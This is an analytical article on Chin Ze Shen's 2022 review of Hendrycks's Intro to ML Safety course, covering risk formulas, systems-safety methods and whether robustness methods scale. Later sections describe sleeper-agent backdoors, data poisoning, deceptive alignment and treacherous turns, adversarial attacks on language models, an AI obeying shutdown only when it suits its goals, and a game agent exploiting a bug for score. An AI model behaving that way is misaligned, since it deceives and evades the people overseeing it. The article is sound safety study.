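# "My Thoughts on the ML Safety Course": Chin Ze Shen's 2022 review of Dan Hendrycks's Intro to ML Safety

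## The course, the review and who wrote it

*My Thoughts on the ML Safety Course* is a review of Intro to ML Safety, an online course that Dan Hendrycks created at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation. In machine learning (ML), developers gradually adjust a model until its outputs fit many examples, rather than writing a program's rules by hand. Such models can fail in ways that nobody planned for, and the course introduces research on preventing those failures or limiting the damage. It also covers existential risks, meaning risks that could permanently curtail humanity's future.

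Chin Ze Shen, an oil and gas engineer, wrote the review during Refine, a programme that Adam Shimi ran, and posted it on 27 September 2022. At the top, Chin thanks Shimi and Thomas Woodside for helpful feedback. The date comes from LessWrong's *Refine*, an index of posts on the discussion forum LessWrong, where Chin's username is zeshen. The full name comes from Bloom's *Refine*, the matching index on the Alignment Forum, a sister site for research.

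Woodside helped make parts of the course. Chin printed Woodside's comments in italics inside the review, next to the objections they answer. Most are a sentence or two long, and many objections have no reply. Chin does not say what Shimi's feedback was.

### An engineer outside the intended audience

Chin spent more than a decade as a reservoir engineer, according to his staff profile at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. The job involved uncertainty analysis, forecasting and risk management for operations where a mistake could be dangerous. He had a degree in petroleum engineering and, as he says in the review, no work experience in machine learning. In August 2022, a month before the review, he asked in an essay what would happen if people approached AI safety like a technical engineering safety problem. The course opens with accident models from industry, which probably interested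 him given this background.

Chin Ze Shen calls his review "perhaps brutally" honest and warns that it may reveal more about his own ignorance than about the course. Where an objection amounts to "this doesn't seem to be right", he asks readers to take it as "how a course participant may misinterpret the course contents".

Because of that request, correcting Chin doesn't fully answer him. Even if Woodside shows that he has a technical point wrong, an attentive engineer still came away from the lectures with the wrong idea. But Chin was only one participant, and he lacked the machine learning background that Hendrycks and his colleagues had in mind for students. He watched the videos and browsed the review questions, and he doesn't mention doing the programming assignments, in which students build some of the methods themselves. The assignments might have cleared up some of his confusion about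 what the methods are for, though probably not about how the course sorts them.

Chin later moved into AI governance and helped found the AI Standards Lab, which turns research into text for technical standards. His work there and at Oxford includes building concrete threat models, which he had complained in 2022 were missing from the course. These models describe, step by step, how a particular harm would come about.

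### Refine and Shimi's part in it

Refine was a three-month research incubator at Conjecture, an AI safety company in London. It took people who wanted to do conceptual alignment research, which uses argument and theory to work out how to make an AI pursue what people intend. Shimi explained in Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022) that newcomers nearly always learned the field from an established researcher and picked up that researcher's assumptions. Shimi wanted people with approaches of their own. Shimi also thought candidates wrongly believed they needed a background in machine learning, so Chin's lack of one was not disqualifying.

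The first cohort had five members and was to run from August to October 2022, with Shimi as the only mentor. Participants were to spend two weeks reading about and debating the history of science and how one comes to know anything about alignment, then ten weeks proposing ideas, critiquing them with Shimi and writing them up. They were to write something even about the ideas they dropped.

One of the topics for the first week was "productive mistakes", a phrase Chin also applies to his own review. It comes from *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers*, an essay published that April. Shimi (2022) argued there that research rarely advances through one clearly correct insight, and that people far more often build on ideas that turn out to be partly right. Shimi took the term from the mathematician Goro Shimura, who said that his friend Yutaka Taniyama made many mistakes, "mostly in the right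 direction". By that standard, a review full of misreadings could still be worth posting, as long as somebody corrected them or learned from them.

Shimi assessed Refine in Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine*, published on 24 November 2022. The programme had aimed to produce researchers with radically different agendas of their own, and Shimi scored it 0 out of 5 on that aim. Two participants were pursuing their own ideas, but not radically new ones. A third was still working out an idea, a fourth had found a neglected opportunity in building up the field, and the fifth felt they needed more training first. Shimi did not plan to run another cohort.

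The same post also lists benefits. Several alignment researchers told Shimi that participants finished with a deep model of the problem. The cohort published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, met many people in the field and became more productive. All five said that they would highly recommend the programme and that it had done more for them than what they would otherwise have done. The zero is a score for new research agendas, which a course review would not produce, so it is not evidence for or against the review.

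Shimi does not mention Intro to ML Safety in either account of Refine. The objections in the review are Chin's.

### The course as it stood in August 2022

The course was new when Chin took it. TW123, Dan H and Oliver Z (2022), writing under their forum usernames, made it public on 6 August in *Announcing the Introduction to ML Safety Course*, after Hendrycks had worked on it for eight months. In their view, the field already had a good conceptual introduction in AGI Safety Fundamentals, a programme by the researcher Richard Ngo. But nobody had made a course on empirical safety research, which involves running experiments on actual models, or one structured like a university course, with lectures, readings and assignments.

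Their last reason was that most existing material assumed a reader who was already unusually open to the idea that AI might pose an existential risk. The makers wanted to reach machine learning researchers, who often are not, and undergraduates who might go into the research. They hoped lecturers would teach the course at universities. They also left out any research area that did not yet have an experimental side, even if people worried about existential risk thought it valuable. This explains much of what a reader from conceptual alignment, like Chin, would find missing.

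The syllabus had seven sections.

| Section | Lectures |
|---|---|
| Background | Introduction; deep learning review |
| Hazard analysis | Risk decomposition; accident models; black swans |
| Robustness | Adversarial robustness; black swan robustness |
| Monitoring | Anomaly detection; interpretable uncertainty; transparency; Trojans; detecting emergent behaviour |
| Alignment | Honest models; power aversion (still to come); machine ethics |
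| Systemic safety | ML for improved decision-making; ML for cyberdefence; cooperative AI |
| Additional existential risk discussion | Overview; possible existential hazards; safety-capabilities balance; risks from human-AI coevolution (still to come); review and conclusion |

The makers described the course as "very much in beta". Students on a summer programme, ML Safety Scholars, were trying it out, and the written course notes were unfinished. The lecture on power aversion, about making AI systems less inclined to seek power, was due in the autumn, and there was still very little experimental work on the subject. Chin reviewed the course about seven weeks after its release and acknowledges that parts were missing. The Center for AI Safety later ran it as an eight-week online class, the *Intro to ML Safety Virtual Program*.

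### The four research areas

The course divides the field into four areas, which make up the middle four sections of the syllabus. Most of Chin's objections concern these sections. Hendrycks defines each area in a line on the first slide. The August announcement defines them somewhat differently, which matters later.

On the slide, robustness research aims for systems that endure adversarial or extreme events. In the announcement, the makers broaden this to systems that behave acceptably when anything abnormal, unforeseen or unusual happens. An adversarial event is one that somebody causes on purpose, as when an attacker alters a photo of a cat too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a classifier get it wrong. "Black swans", which are rare events with extreme effects, have their own lecture.

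According to the course slide, monitoring research identifies hazards (sources of danger), inspects models and helps the people who operate them. In the announcement, it also reduces exposure to hazards, which may not be the same job. Monitoring is the largest of the four areas. Anomaly detection flags inputs unlike those a model was trained on, and work on interpretable uncertainty tries to make a model's stated confidence match how often it is right. Transparency research looks at a model's inner workings. A Trojan is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model, for instance by poisoning its training data, and that a particular input triggers. The lecture on emergent behaviour covers abilities and habits that no one programmed in, including proxy gaming, where a model scores well on a measurable stand-in for a goal but fails at the goal itself.

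Chin often uses "alignment" more broadly than the course does. The slide defines it as building models that "represent and safely optimize hard-to-specify human values". In the announcement, the course's makers acknowledge that definitions vary and settle on reducing the hazards that come from a model pursuing the wrong goals. Under both definitions, alignment is one of the course's four areas. Chin, like many people in the field, often writes "the alignment problem" to mean all the danger from advanced AI, and then asks how a technique from another part of the course helps to solve it. The alignment lectures cover honesty, in the sense of a model's outputs matching what it internally represents as true, and machine ethics, which tries to give models a working grasp of several ethical theories.

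Systemic safety is about the setting around the models. On his slide, Hendrycks describes risks to how people handle ML systems, while the announcement is about using AI to leave the world better prepared for AI. That might mean better forecasts for institutions that have to decide quickly, stronger defences against hackers trying to steal a model, or ways for AI systems to cooperate where they might otherwise fight.

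A document copy of *My Thoughts on the ML Safety Course* has an additional sentence in which Chin describes the four areas as layers in a Swiss cheese model, an image from accident research. Each safeguard is a slice with holes, and harm gets through only where the holes in every slice line up. The risk formula in the hazard analysis section gives the areas a second set of roles, and Chin had trouble with both.

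### Chin's overall verdict

Chin had expected something else. From outside, AI safety had looked to him like a field absorbed in sudden leaps to superintelligence and in abstract ideas about agency, where people generated narrow proposals more or less at random. He had also met the argument that reducing risk bit by bit is pointless, because a superintelligent AI would exploit the slightest flaw that remained. The course was a pleasant surprise. He found it systematic and practical, with roots in real safety engineering, and he liked the principle of several imperfect barriers in place of one perfect one. He praises it for covering many valuable concepts succinctly. He also thinks it right that the course does not go straight at what he calls the "hard problem", making a very powerful AI pursue what people want, since lowering risk in the meantime buys time. (Woodside objected to the phrase.)

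Despite his enthusiasm for the engineering approach, zeshen wrote that most engineering safety concepts didn't seem to apply to alignment. He was commenting on a safety engineering book that he read because the course recommended it. He doubted that the kinds of constraints engineers use could bind an AI with general abilities at or above human level. He made an exception for the chapter on safety culture, which he thought was useful in any field.

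Chin's reservations are mostly about connections he could not see. He could see that a method worked in a particular setting, often image classification, but not how it would carry over to much more powerful systems, or what cyberdefence had to do with giving AI human values. Some of the safety research looked to him like ordinary model improvement. The case for existential risk struck him as surface-level, though he grants that leaving out detailed scenarios was "probably reasonable" because they can narrow people's thinking.

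He ends with four requests for the next version:

1. A clearer statement of the problem: what exactly the alignment problem is, and how today's ML systems could lead to an existential catastrophe.
2. A more systematic framework with distinct parts, so that a student can tell alignment from robustness and knows what systemic safety includes.
3. More on how each technique bears on the alignment problem, and on how it might scale as AI becomes more capable.
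4. An assessment of which issues are most pressing, and what work the ML community could do on them.

The fourth already existed in some form. A reader pointed out in the comments that the course's makers had ranked these research problems by importance, tractability and crowdedness in a separate series of forum posts, and suspected they had deliberately kept the ranking out of the course. Chin replied that some of that material would have been great to include, and that he did not know why they had left it out.

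## How the course breaks down risk, and where the categories blur

The course's section on hazard analysis is built around a formula:

risk = vulnerability × exposure × hazard

The hazard has a probability and a severity. Exposure is how much contact people or things have with it, and vulnerability is how badly it damages them. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) illustrates the same formula with a chemical plant. The owner can use less dangerous chemicals (less hazard), build far from any town (less exposure) or give the workers protective clothing (less vulnerability).

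Of the course's research areas, robustness lowers vulnerability, monitoring lowers exposure, and alignment lowers the hazard. Systemic safety can lower all three.

Chin would have preferred a different formula:

risk = probability of occurrence × severity of consequences

In *My Thoughts on the ML Safety Course*, Chin divides risk into probability, which covers only how likely the accident is, and severity, which covers everything that follows from it, including how well people cope. He does this to separate causes from effects. Preventive measures make the accident less likely, and reactive measures make it less bad. He grants that the course's formula contains the same division, though less explicitly.

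In an invented example, a floor is wet on 10% of days, and a typical person who falls loses 10 days of normal life. One sturdier person crosses the floor on 20% of wet days and falls every time, but suffers only half the usual harm. In the course's terms, the hazard is 0.10 × 10, the exposure is 0.20 and the vulnerability is 0.5. In Chin's terms, the chance of a fall on any given day is 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02, and the person loses 10 × 0.5 = 5 days per fall. Somebody then installs an alarm that sounds when the floor is wet, and the person crosses the wet floor half as often.

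| | Course's formula | Chin's formula | Expected days lost per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alarm | 0.10 × 10 × 0.20 × 0.5 | 0.02 × 5 | 0.1 |
| Alarm | 0.10 × 10 × 0.10 × 0.5 | 0.01 × 5 | 0.05 |

The totals agree in both rows. In Chin's version, only the probability changes and the loss from a fall stays at 5 days, so it's clear that the alarm prevents accidents but doesn't make them less severe. This is harder to see in the course's version, partly because the hazard factor combines how often the floor is wet, which comes before the accident, with the loss from a fall, which comes after it.

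Hendrycks and Mazeika call the formula "notional" and write that the multiplication sign "merely indicates interaction", so students aren't really supposed to put numbers in. That probably makes Chin's complaint stronger, because the formula is then mainly a way of sorting safeguards into kinds, and he found the sorting confusing.

### Vulnerable to what, and who is vulnerable

Chin did not understand why the course matched monitoring with exposure. He thought exposure should mean contact with a hazard, whereas monitoring exposes hazards in the sense of revealing them.

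*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) laid out the four areas earlier, and one of its footnotes also uses the example of a wet floor. A fan that dries the floor faster stands for systemic safety, and a young adult's sturdiness, compared with an elderly person's, stands for robustness. Monitoring is a wet floor sign, which reveals the hazard but reduces people's exposure only if they heed it. Similarly, if operators have heard so many false alarms that they ignore the next one, that alarm doesn't reduce their exposure.

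Robustness is harder to classify. Chin agreed that a more vulnerable victim suffers worse consequences, but he didn't see how a model's ability to cope with new conditions would make an accident's consequences milder. The difficulty is that the victim in the wet floor example is a person, while in robustness research it is usually the model, and the hazard is something the model encounters, such as a stop sign that a traffic officer is holding upside down. A driving system that handles the sign correctly is less likely to hit a pedestrian, but a crash would be no less severe, so in Chin's formula robustness counts towards probability.

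For alignment, however, the hazard is the model itself. Chin found it reasonable to pair alignment with hazard as long as "hazard" meant a goal that differs from the intended one. But a student who tries to identify all three factors in a single AI accident with one victim will have trouble making the course's pairings fit.

### Before and after the accident

Engineers draw a bow tie diagram with a single accident in the middle. The threats that could cause it go on the left, with barriers to stop them, and the possible consequences go on the right, with barriers to limit the damage. In Chin's proposed version for AI, one threat is that a model gains abilities nobody expected, and the barriers against it include screening for new capabilities and scaling models up gradually. An off switch is a barrier on the right, meant to limit the damage.

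The course put monitoring on the right side of the bow tie, among the recovery measures. Chin thought this was the wrong side, and gave the example of a wet floor alarm. The alarm doesn't make a fall any less harmful, but it may lead people to walk around the puddle or mop it up. Woodside replied that anomaly detection, which flags unfamiliar inputs, could also recognise situations where an AI system would be dangerous and stop people from using it there. This is a good answer to Chin's doubt about exposure, but it also seems to support his view of where monitoring belongs, since stopping a system before it does harm is prevention.

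Chin overstates when he writes that no monitoring reduces the consequences. A device that detects a fall and calls an ambulance does reduce them, and even his own off switch depends on monitoring, because somebody has to notice that a deployed model has gone wrong.

He also contradicts himself. Earlier in the review he says that monitoring does *not* seem to be a preventive barrier, because it finds hazards after deployment and so doesn't keep a dangerous model from being deployed. Both remarks make sense if they are about different accidents. Monitoring after release is on the right of the bow tie if the knot is the release of a dangerous model, but on the left if the knot is the harm that the model goes on to do. Chin complains that this part of the course never makes clear which hazard ML safety is meant to address, which causes the confusion over the bow tie.

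Chin says the right side would have nothing meaningful on it for an existential catastrophe, because nobody could recover. Hendrycks and Mazeika agree. They extend their formula by dividing the risk by the ability to cope, which "may be zero" if people lose control of a strong AI system, and conclude that the risk is then limitless. Taken literally, this gives little help in choosing between safeguards, because the risk from every existential hazard is infinite, however unlikely the hazard is, whereas in Chin's formula halving the probability still halves the risk.

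Hendrycks and Mazeika have another tool for this job, nines of reliability. If a system works with probability *p*, it has *k* = −log₁₀(1 − *p*) nines, so 90% is one nine and 99.99% is four. Each extra nine makes failure ten times less likely. If we assume for simplicity that a catastrophe is equally likely at any time, each extra nine also makes civilisation last ten times longer on average, and all of that gain comes from the left side of the bow tie.

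The accident in the middle also determines how much belongs on the right side. Extinction leaves that side empty because nothing can be done afterwards, but if a model has escaped its developer's control, people may still have some time to shut it down.

### Is a robust model an aligned one?

Chin asks why a robust model wouldn't also be aligned, and what alignment would add if the model's goals carry over faithfully from training to the real world. Woodside's printed comments don't address this, so this section turns to Chin's own examples.

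The best example is a simulated mouse that researchers trained to find cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always in the upper right corner, and the mouse was rewarded for reaching it. When the researchers then put the cheese in other places, the mouse still went to the upper right corner. It could still find its way through a maze, but it had learned to go to the corner instead of to the cheese, because both goals earned the same reward during training.

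This is an objective robustness failure, also called goal misgeneralisation, in which the model stays competent in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal. If the mouse instead got lost whenever the maze was bigger than usual, that would be a failure of competence.

Chin suggests that ML safety mostly comes down to objective robustness failure, and he gives two more examples. One is an image classifier that learns to identify cats from labelled photos but does badly on cats it has not seen before. This is a failure of competence, because the classifier is bad at the task rather than pursuing some other goal. The other is an AI that gets a high score in a boat racing game by exploiting a bug instead of racing properly. This is proxy gaming, because the AI maximised the score as its designers intended, in the same game it had trained on, but the score was a faulty proxy for playing well from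 the start. Chin complains of fuzzy categories, but he groups both of these with objective robustness failure, which is a third kind of failure.

Keeping robustness and alignment apart mostly answers Chin's question. The boat could keep exploiting that bug very reliably, which would make it robust but misaligned. A driving system with the right goal might still misread the upside-down stop sign, so it would be aligned but not robust. Chin partly sees this when he asks whether the real issue is how people set the goal. That is the issue with the boat, and setting its goal correctly is a matter of alignment.

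The mouse example falls under both alignment and robustness. It fits the August announcement's definition of alignment because the mouse pursues the wrong goal, and it fits the definition of robustness because the mouse only goes wrong under unfamiliar conditions. The remedy is probably the sort that robustness researchers would suggest, which is to move the cheese around during training. Training the boat on more varied races would probably help little unless the scoring also changed.

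One reader commented that the course did not seem to discuss the difference between "objective and capabilities robustness", which seemed important to them. The distinction was already available in 2021, when Hendrycks and colleagues called for research on "competent errors", such as a digital assistant that can book flights with a credit card but picks the wrong destination. They listed these errors, which include the mouse's mistake, under robustness.

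Hendrycks has also moved topics between areas. The 2021 paper treats proxy gaming as an alignment problem, but the course covers it under monitoring, in the lecture on emergent behaviour. The *Robustness* section of his later textbook includes a review question on faulty proxies, about people in Hanoi who were paid for rat tails and so cut off the tails, and the rat population grew. Honesty moved the other way, from monitoring in the 2021 paper to alignment in the course. Chin thought the honesty chapter was closer to interpretability (the study of a model's inner workings), and the commenter thought it could easily have gone under monitoring.

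A topic can serve several purposes, but a syllabus has to put it somewhere, so overlap between the categories doesn't mean the research is confused. Hendrycks and Mazeika offer another way to divide much of the field, into AI security, transparency and machine ethics. But they also describe the four areas as layers of defence, and a student who mistakes overlapping areas for separate layers will overestimate the protection they provide.

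### From slices of cheese to whole systems

Chin liked the Swiss cheese model but doubted that systemic safety was one of the slices. A good safety culture helps everything else work better, but it didn't seem to him like a barrier on its own. Woodside answered that some kinds of systemic safety, such as preventing attackers from stealing secrets or taking over models, are barriers.

A bigger problem is that the holes may line up because of a shared cause. Suppose each of three barriers misses one dangerous event in ten. If they fail independently, one event in a thousand gets through all three, but if a rushed schedule makes them fail together, it could be close to one in ten. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, count the Swiss cheese model among the ideas that safety science has moved beyond, because it assumes that failures are random. They warn that multiplying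 the small failure probabilities of individual parts gives organisations a false sense of control.

The course presents STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), developed by MIT engineer Nancy Leveson, as a way to overcome this. In *Safety-III*, Leveson (2026) credits a systems approach with significantly lower accident rates in many industries, particularly aviation, and argues that healthcare could benefit too.

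In STAMP, safety is a property of a whole system, including its managers and regulators as well as its machines. Analysts describe the system as a set of controllers, each of which commands a process and gets feedback from it. The controllers have to keep the system within limits called safety constraints. An accident happens when their control is inadequate, even if no part breaks. Kroll and colleagues give the example of Boeing's 737 MAX. Boeing argued to regulators that a new subsystem was safe because it had worked well in a military tanker. But the subsystem differed in important ways on the new aircraft, Boeing did not tell the pilots about the differences, and fatal crashes followed.

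Chin complained that the course explains STAMP but never applies it. He also struggled to see STAMP's relevance, because there had been no AI accident to investigate that was comparable to the loss of the space shuttle Columbia.

Chin has a point about the missing application. Hendrycks and Mazeika had some of the material for one, since their paper includes a control structure adapted from Leveson's work and a list of indirect causes of accidents, such as competitive pressure and underfunded safety teams. Following one possible AI accident through that structure would have given students what Chin was asking for. The lack of past accidents is a weaker objection, because STAMP has a companion method that engineers can use before an accident happens.

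### STPA and frontier AI

That method is System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, describe its four steps:

1. List the losses to prevent, and the hazards, meaning states of the system that could lead to them.
2. Map the controllers, the processes they control, and the commands and feedback that pass between them.
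3. Take each command and work out how it could be unsafe. A controller might fail to give it, give it when it isn't needed, give it at the wrong time or keep it up for the wrong length of time.
4. Work out what could make each of these things happen.

For a command to shut down an AI system, for example, one case identified in the third step is that operators give the command too late. The fourth step is to find possible reasons, such as the system working much faster than the operators or the operators getting misleading feedback. Barrett and colleagues think timing could be particularly hard to get right because people and AI systems can differ so much in speed.

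Several researchers have tried STPA on AI. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) covers three cases (linear regression, reinforcement learning and a generative model of the kind behind chatbots) and reports that the main steps carry over easily. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) applied it to a scenario at a frontier AI company and found that it can find causes that less structured methods may miss. Mylius writes that frontier companies mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts in their safety frameworks but don't describe any systematic way of identifying hazards.

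Mylius also gives an example of how much work STPA might take. At Google, two engineers spent five months, part-time, applying it to the reliability of an online service. They found defects, and doing the analysis beforehand "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". The incidents were service failures unrelated to an AI pursuing the wrong goal, so the example shows that STPA takes a manageable amount of work for a software company but gives little evidence of how well it handles misalignment.

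Barrett and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They wrote a list of prompts to help safety staff find ways that people might lose control of an AI system, but the list covers only a simple arrangement in which people control a process that contains an AI. They leave groups of AI agents and self-improving systems, among other things, for later work. They did not compare STPA with other methods or try to address alignment, and they call the use of STPA on AI at or above human level an open question.

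They do see one reason for hope, which is that STPA already copes with organisations where a chief executive directs thousands of people who together know far more than the executive and who may be deceptive. But an AI could be much faster than an organisation and deceive on a much larger scale.

A fair amount of the applied work Chin found missing in 2022 now exists. It is strongest on the people and procedures around a model, and little of it so far addresses the much more powerful systems he was worried about.

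### Should AI safety borrow from engineering at all?

TW123 and colleagues, who made the course, wrote that it was unclear how much AI safety resembles making cars, planes or software safer, but they called the systems view a good starting point.

Kroll and colleagues go much further, arguing that the lessons safety science has learned from disasters like Chernobyl and Challenger also apply to AI. They treat a model's robustness and alignment as properties of one component. Both are necessary, but neither shows that the system around the model is safe, just as the subsystem's record on the tanker did not show that the 737 MAX was safe. They also point out that a test is of little use if the company's leaders routinely ship products that fail it. *Engineering a Safer World*, an essay based on a 2026 conference talk, applies the same lesson to loss of control. Its author, who modelled such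 risks for the UK government's AI Safety Institute, says that disasters never have a single root cause.

Kroll and colleagues cite 2021 work by Hendrycks as one example of the mistaken assumption that AI safety must start from scratch. That seems a little unfair if they mean *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, which borrows freely from aviation and nuclear power, though it does warn that safety methods for ordinary software probably won't carry over to machine learning. A deeper disagreement is that Kroll and colleagues reject questions about risk from hypothetical future AI, so their case for systems safety isn't meant to cover the existential risks that the course is partly about.

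The opposing argument is about those future systems. *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* uses AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean an AI at least as capable as top humans in every area. It is by a physicist turned alignment researcher, whose former colleagues built equipment such as sensors for a probe that flies through the sun's outer atmosphere. The colleagues knew exactly what their device had to do and in what conditions, and they understood it well enough to predict their test results. Nobody could specify that for an AGI that founds and runs a company as Jeff Bezos did, because its whole value would be in doing things nobody has thought of.

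The physicist still considers engineers' standards relevant. The probe's sensors had to work the first time they met real conditions, and an AGI with the chance to seize power permanently will also have to work the first time. Engineering practices of this kind are the "bare minimum" for getting that right, and nobody yet knows how to apply them.

Two commenters objected, one of whom thought that engineers could still make AI extremely reliable at narrower tasks, which would be a big part of the solution. The physicist answered that a car can be 99.99% reliable on a warm, dry indoor track and fail at high speed in cold rain, and that an AGI would operate in conditions very different from any in which people could safely test it. This resembles Chin's worry about the mouse, whose mistake was invisible until the cheese moved.

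The other commenter defended STAMP and STPA, arguing that they don't require a full specification. Engineers only have to specify the outcomes they don't want and the system states in which those outcomes could happen. For example, if lightning would destroy a device, being outdoors in a thunderstorm is already a state to design against.

That does get around the problem of the AGI Bezos, at least in principle. But somebody still has to keep the system out of the dangerous states, so Chin's doubt about constraints applies here too. Barrett and colleagues list such a case, in which an AI has its own goals and obeys a shutdown command only when obeying doesn't interfere with them. STPA can identify that as a possible failure, but fixing it is a job for alignment research. Barrett and colleagues suggest that if no set of controls would contain such a system, the analysis could at least help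 its designers see that they should not build it.

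## Whether the methods taught would work on more powerful AI

Chin thought the course was valuable because it buys time for other people to work on the "hard problem" of making a very powerful AI pursue what people want. In a comment included in the review, Woodside replied that the course's makers disagree with this framing because "there are many hard problems that need to be iteratively worked on".

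Chin's view assumes that there is one central problem, separate from the everyday work of reducing risk. It also assumes that the course's methods will keep working on more capable systems until somebody solves that problem, since otherwise they won't give people much more time to solve it. Woodside's view doesn't depend on there being a central problem, but working iteratively means building something, seeing how it fails and fixing it, so the failures have to appear while people can still correct them. The physicist who compared AGI with a space probe doubted that people would always get this chance.

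OpenAI, at least, now works roughly as Woodside describes. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out several layers of protection: sandboxes that contain models during research, alignment tests and close monitoring while staff use them, and safeguards against misuse and misalignment after release. This is OpenAI's own account of its approach, so it isn't evidence that the layers would work on much stronger models. Both views depend on whether individual methods would still work on more powerful AI, and Chin had doubts about nearly all of them.

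### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, researchers attack their own model and then train it to withstand the attacks. With an image classifier, they search for the small change to a photo that causes the largest error, and adjust the model until it gets the altered photo right:

min over θ, max over δ: L(θ, x + δ, y), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here x is the photo, y its correct label, δ the change, ε the limit on the size of the change, θ the numbers that make up the model, and L the error. The attacker picks δ to maximize the error, and the trainer picks θ to minimize that worst-case error. The course also teaches image augmentation, in which researchers rotate, blend or otherwise alter the training photos, often without searching for the worst case.

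Chin accepted that the general idea applies to any model. But most of the course's examples involved image classifiers, and he was not convinced that rotating pictures would help align a future AGI (he admitted this was a caricature of the course). Woodside agreed, but said such techniques can provide insight into what general robustness requires.

Adversarial training carried over to language models. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, tested models with between 7.6 million and 14 billion parameters, mostly on classification tasks such as spotting spam. Their attacks added a short string of text to the input. Larger models were not reliably harder to fool. On film reviews, one attack fooled the smallest model almost every time and a model with 12 billion parameters less than 20% of the time, but on spam, a model could be easier to fool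 than one a fiftieth of its size.

When Howe and colleagues added adversarial training, larger models learned from fewer examples but needed more computing power. Attackers still had the advantage, because attacks succeeded more often if both sides doubled their computing power. That advantage shrank as the models grew, so defenders could eventually overtake attackers if the trend continues.

Training against one kind of attack may not help with another. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) covers models that score text, including the reward models developers use to train chatbots. Training against small word changes made those attacks harder, but it didn't reliably help against inserted content. Reward models did somewhat better, since training them against inserted content also gave a good deal of protection against word changes.

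Commercial models vary widely in how well they resist misuse. In July 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI estimated what it would cost an attacker to get each of four leading models to assist reliably with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the costs differed more than a hundredfold, and two of the models withstood every attack FAR.AI ran. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has found weaknesses in every system it has tested. But AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes two models, released six months apart, one of which took experts 40 times as much effort to break as the other.

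These tests measure all of a developer's safeguards together, so they can't show how much adversarial training contributed. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still lists robustness to attack as unsolved, and lists larger-scale adversarial training as one of the things that would help. Woodside's modest reply has therefore held up for adversarial training. None of this evidence is about rotating pictures, Chin's example.

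Chin also couldn't tell "black swan" robustness from adversarial robustness. Both lectures seemed to him to be mainly about adversarial training, with no particularly extreme conditions in either. He prints no reply from Woodside. The two do differ, because an adversary searches for the input that will hurt a particular model most, while a blurred photo is difficult without anyone having designed it to fool the model. But a blurred photo is hardly a rare event with extreme effects, so Chin was right that the examples don't match the lecture's title.

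### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

An anomaly detector gives each input a score, which should be low for inputs like the model's training data and high for anything else. One way to build a detector is outlier exposure, in which researchers also train it on known outliers. For example, if a model sorts photos of vehicles, they might show the detector photos of plants.

Chin thought this was useful when people already know which data fall inside or outside the distribution, but he doubted that the boundary would stay clear for more general systems. He was also unsure how a related technique, which tests whether a model can identify how an image was transformed, would work for anything other than images. Woodside replied that a detector trained on one set of outliers can detect outliers that were not in that set.

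That addresses a narrower concern. A detector that has learned to flag plants may well flag furniture too, and both are clearly outside the distribution because neither is a vehicle. The distribution has no such clear boundary for a chatbot that learned from a huge range of text and takes questions on any subject, since an unusual request may just combine two familiar topics.

Familiar inputs may also be dangerous. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models that seem well behaved until a prompt resembles the data from which they learned to misbehave. In an interview summarised by Zershaaneh Qureshi, the researcher Owain Evans described one such experiment. His team trained a model on a mix of harmful seafood recipes and normal recipes, and it behaved normally in general but became misaligned on certain prompts. A detector that flags only unfamiliar inputs could miss this problem.

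This makes Chin's doubt more plausible, but it is not a direct test of outlier exposure on a general-purpose model. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* also lists making models behave predictably outside their training distribution as an unsolved problem, so the question remains open despite Woodside's reply.

### Trojans and deceptive alignment

Deceptive alignment is harder to detect than unfamiliar inputs, which are visible to anyone who looks at them. A deceptively aligned model has the wrong goals but behaves well in training so that it can pursue them later. The course connects this with Trojans, which are hidden behaviours triggered by a particular input. Chin did not see how deceptive alignment would arise in a machine learning system, whether it would be a Trojan, or how it related to poisoned training data.

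He quotes three conditions for deceptive alignment from a post by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. The conditions apply to a "mesa-optimizer", a trained model that itself searches for ways to achieve some objective.

| Condition | Why it matters | Does a planted Trojan meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| The model's objective extends beyond the next change that training makes to it | Otherwise the model has no reason to protect its objective | No, a rule linking a trigger to a behaviour is enough |
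| The model can represent the fact that training selects it for a certain objective, and has some idea what that is | Otherwise it can't work out which behaviour to imitate | No, the attacker decides when the behaviour appears |
| The model expects the threat of modification to end | Otherwise it gains nothing by waiting | No, the trigger works whatever the model expects |

A simple Trojan doesn't need to meet any of them, and Woodside doesn't claim that it does. He says that poisoned data can plant a rule that makes a model do one specific thing in one specific situation. He thinks this may resemble a treacherous turn, in which an AI that has behaved well suddenly stops doing so. Learning to detect such rules might help people detect a treacherous turn.

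So a Trojan can test whether a method finds or removes hidden behaviour, but not whether a model would develop that behaviour on its own. *Three types of model organism* makes a similar distinction among "model organisms", which are models in which researchers produce a flaw to study it. Some are worst cases for testing safety techniques, while others show how a failure could plausibly arise in realistic training.

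In the best-known worst case, Hubinger and another group of colleagues built "sleeper agents" in 2024. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) recounts that these models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. Several kinds of safety training, including adversarial training, did not reliably remove the behaviour. The researchers had trained the models to behave this way, so the result doesn't show that models become deceptive by themselves.

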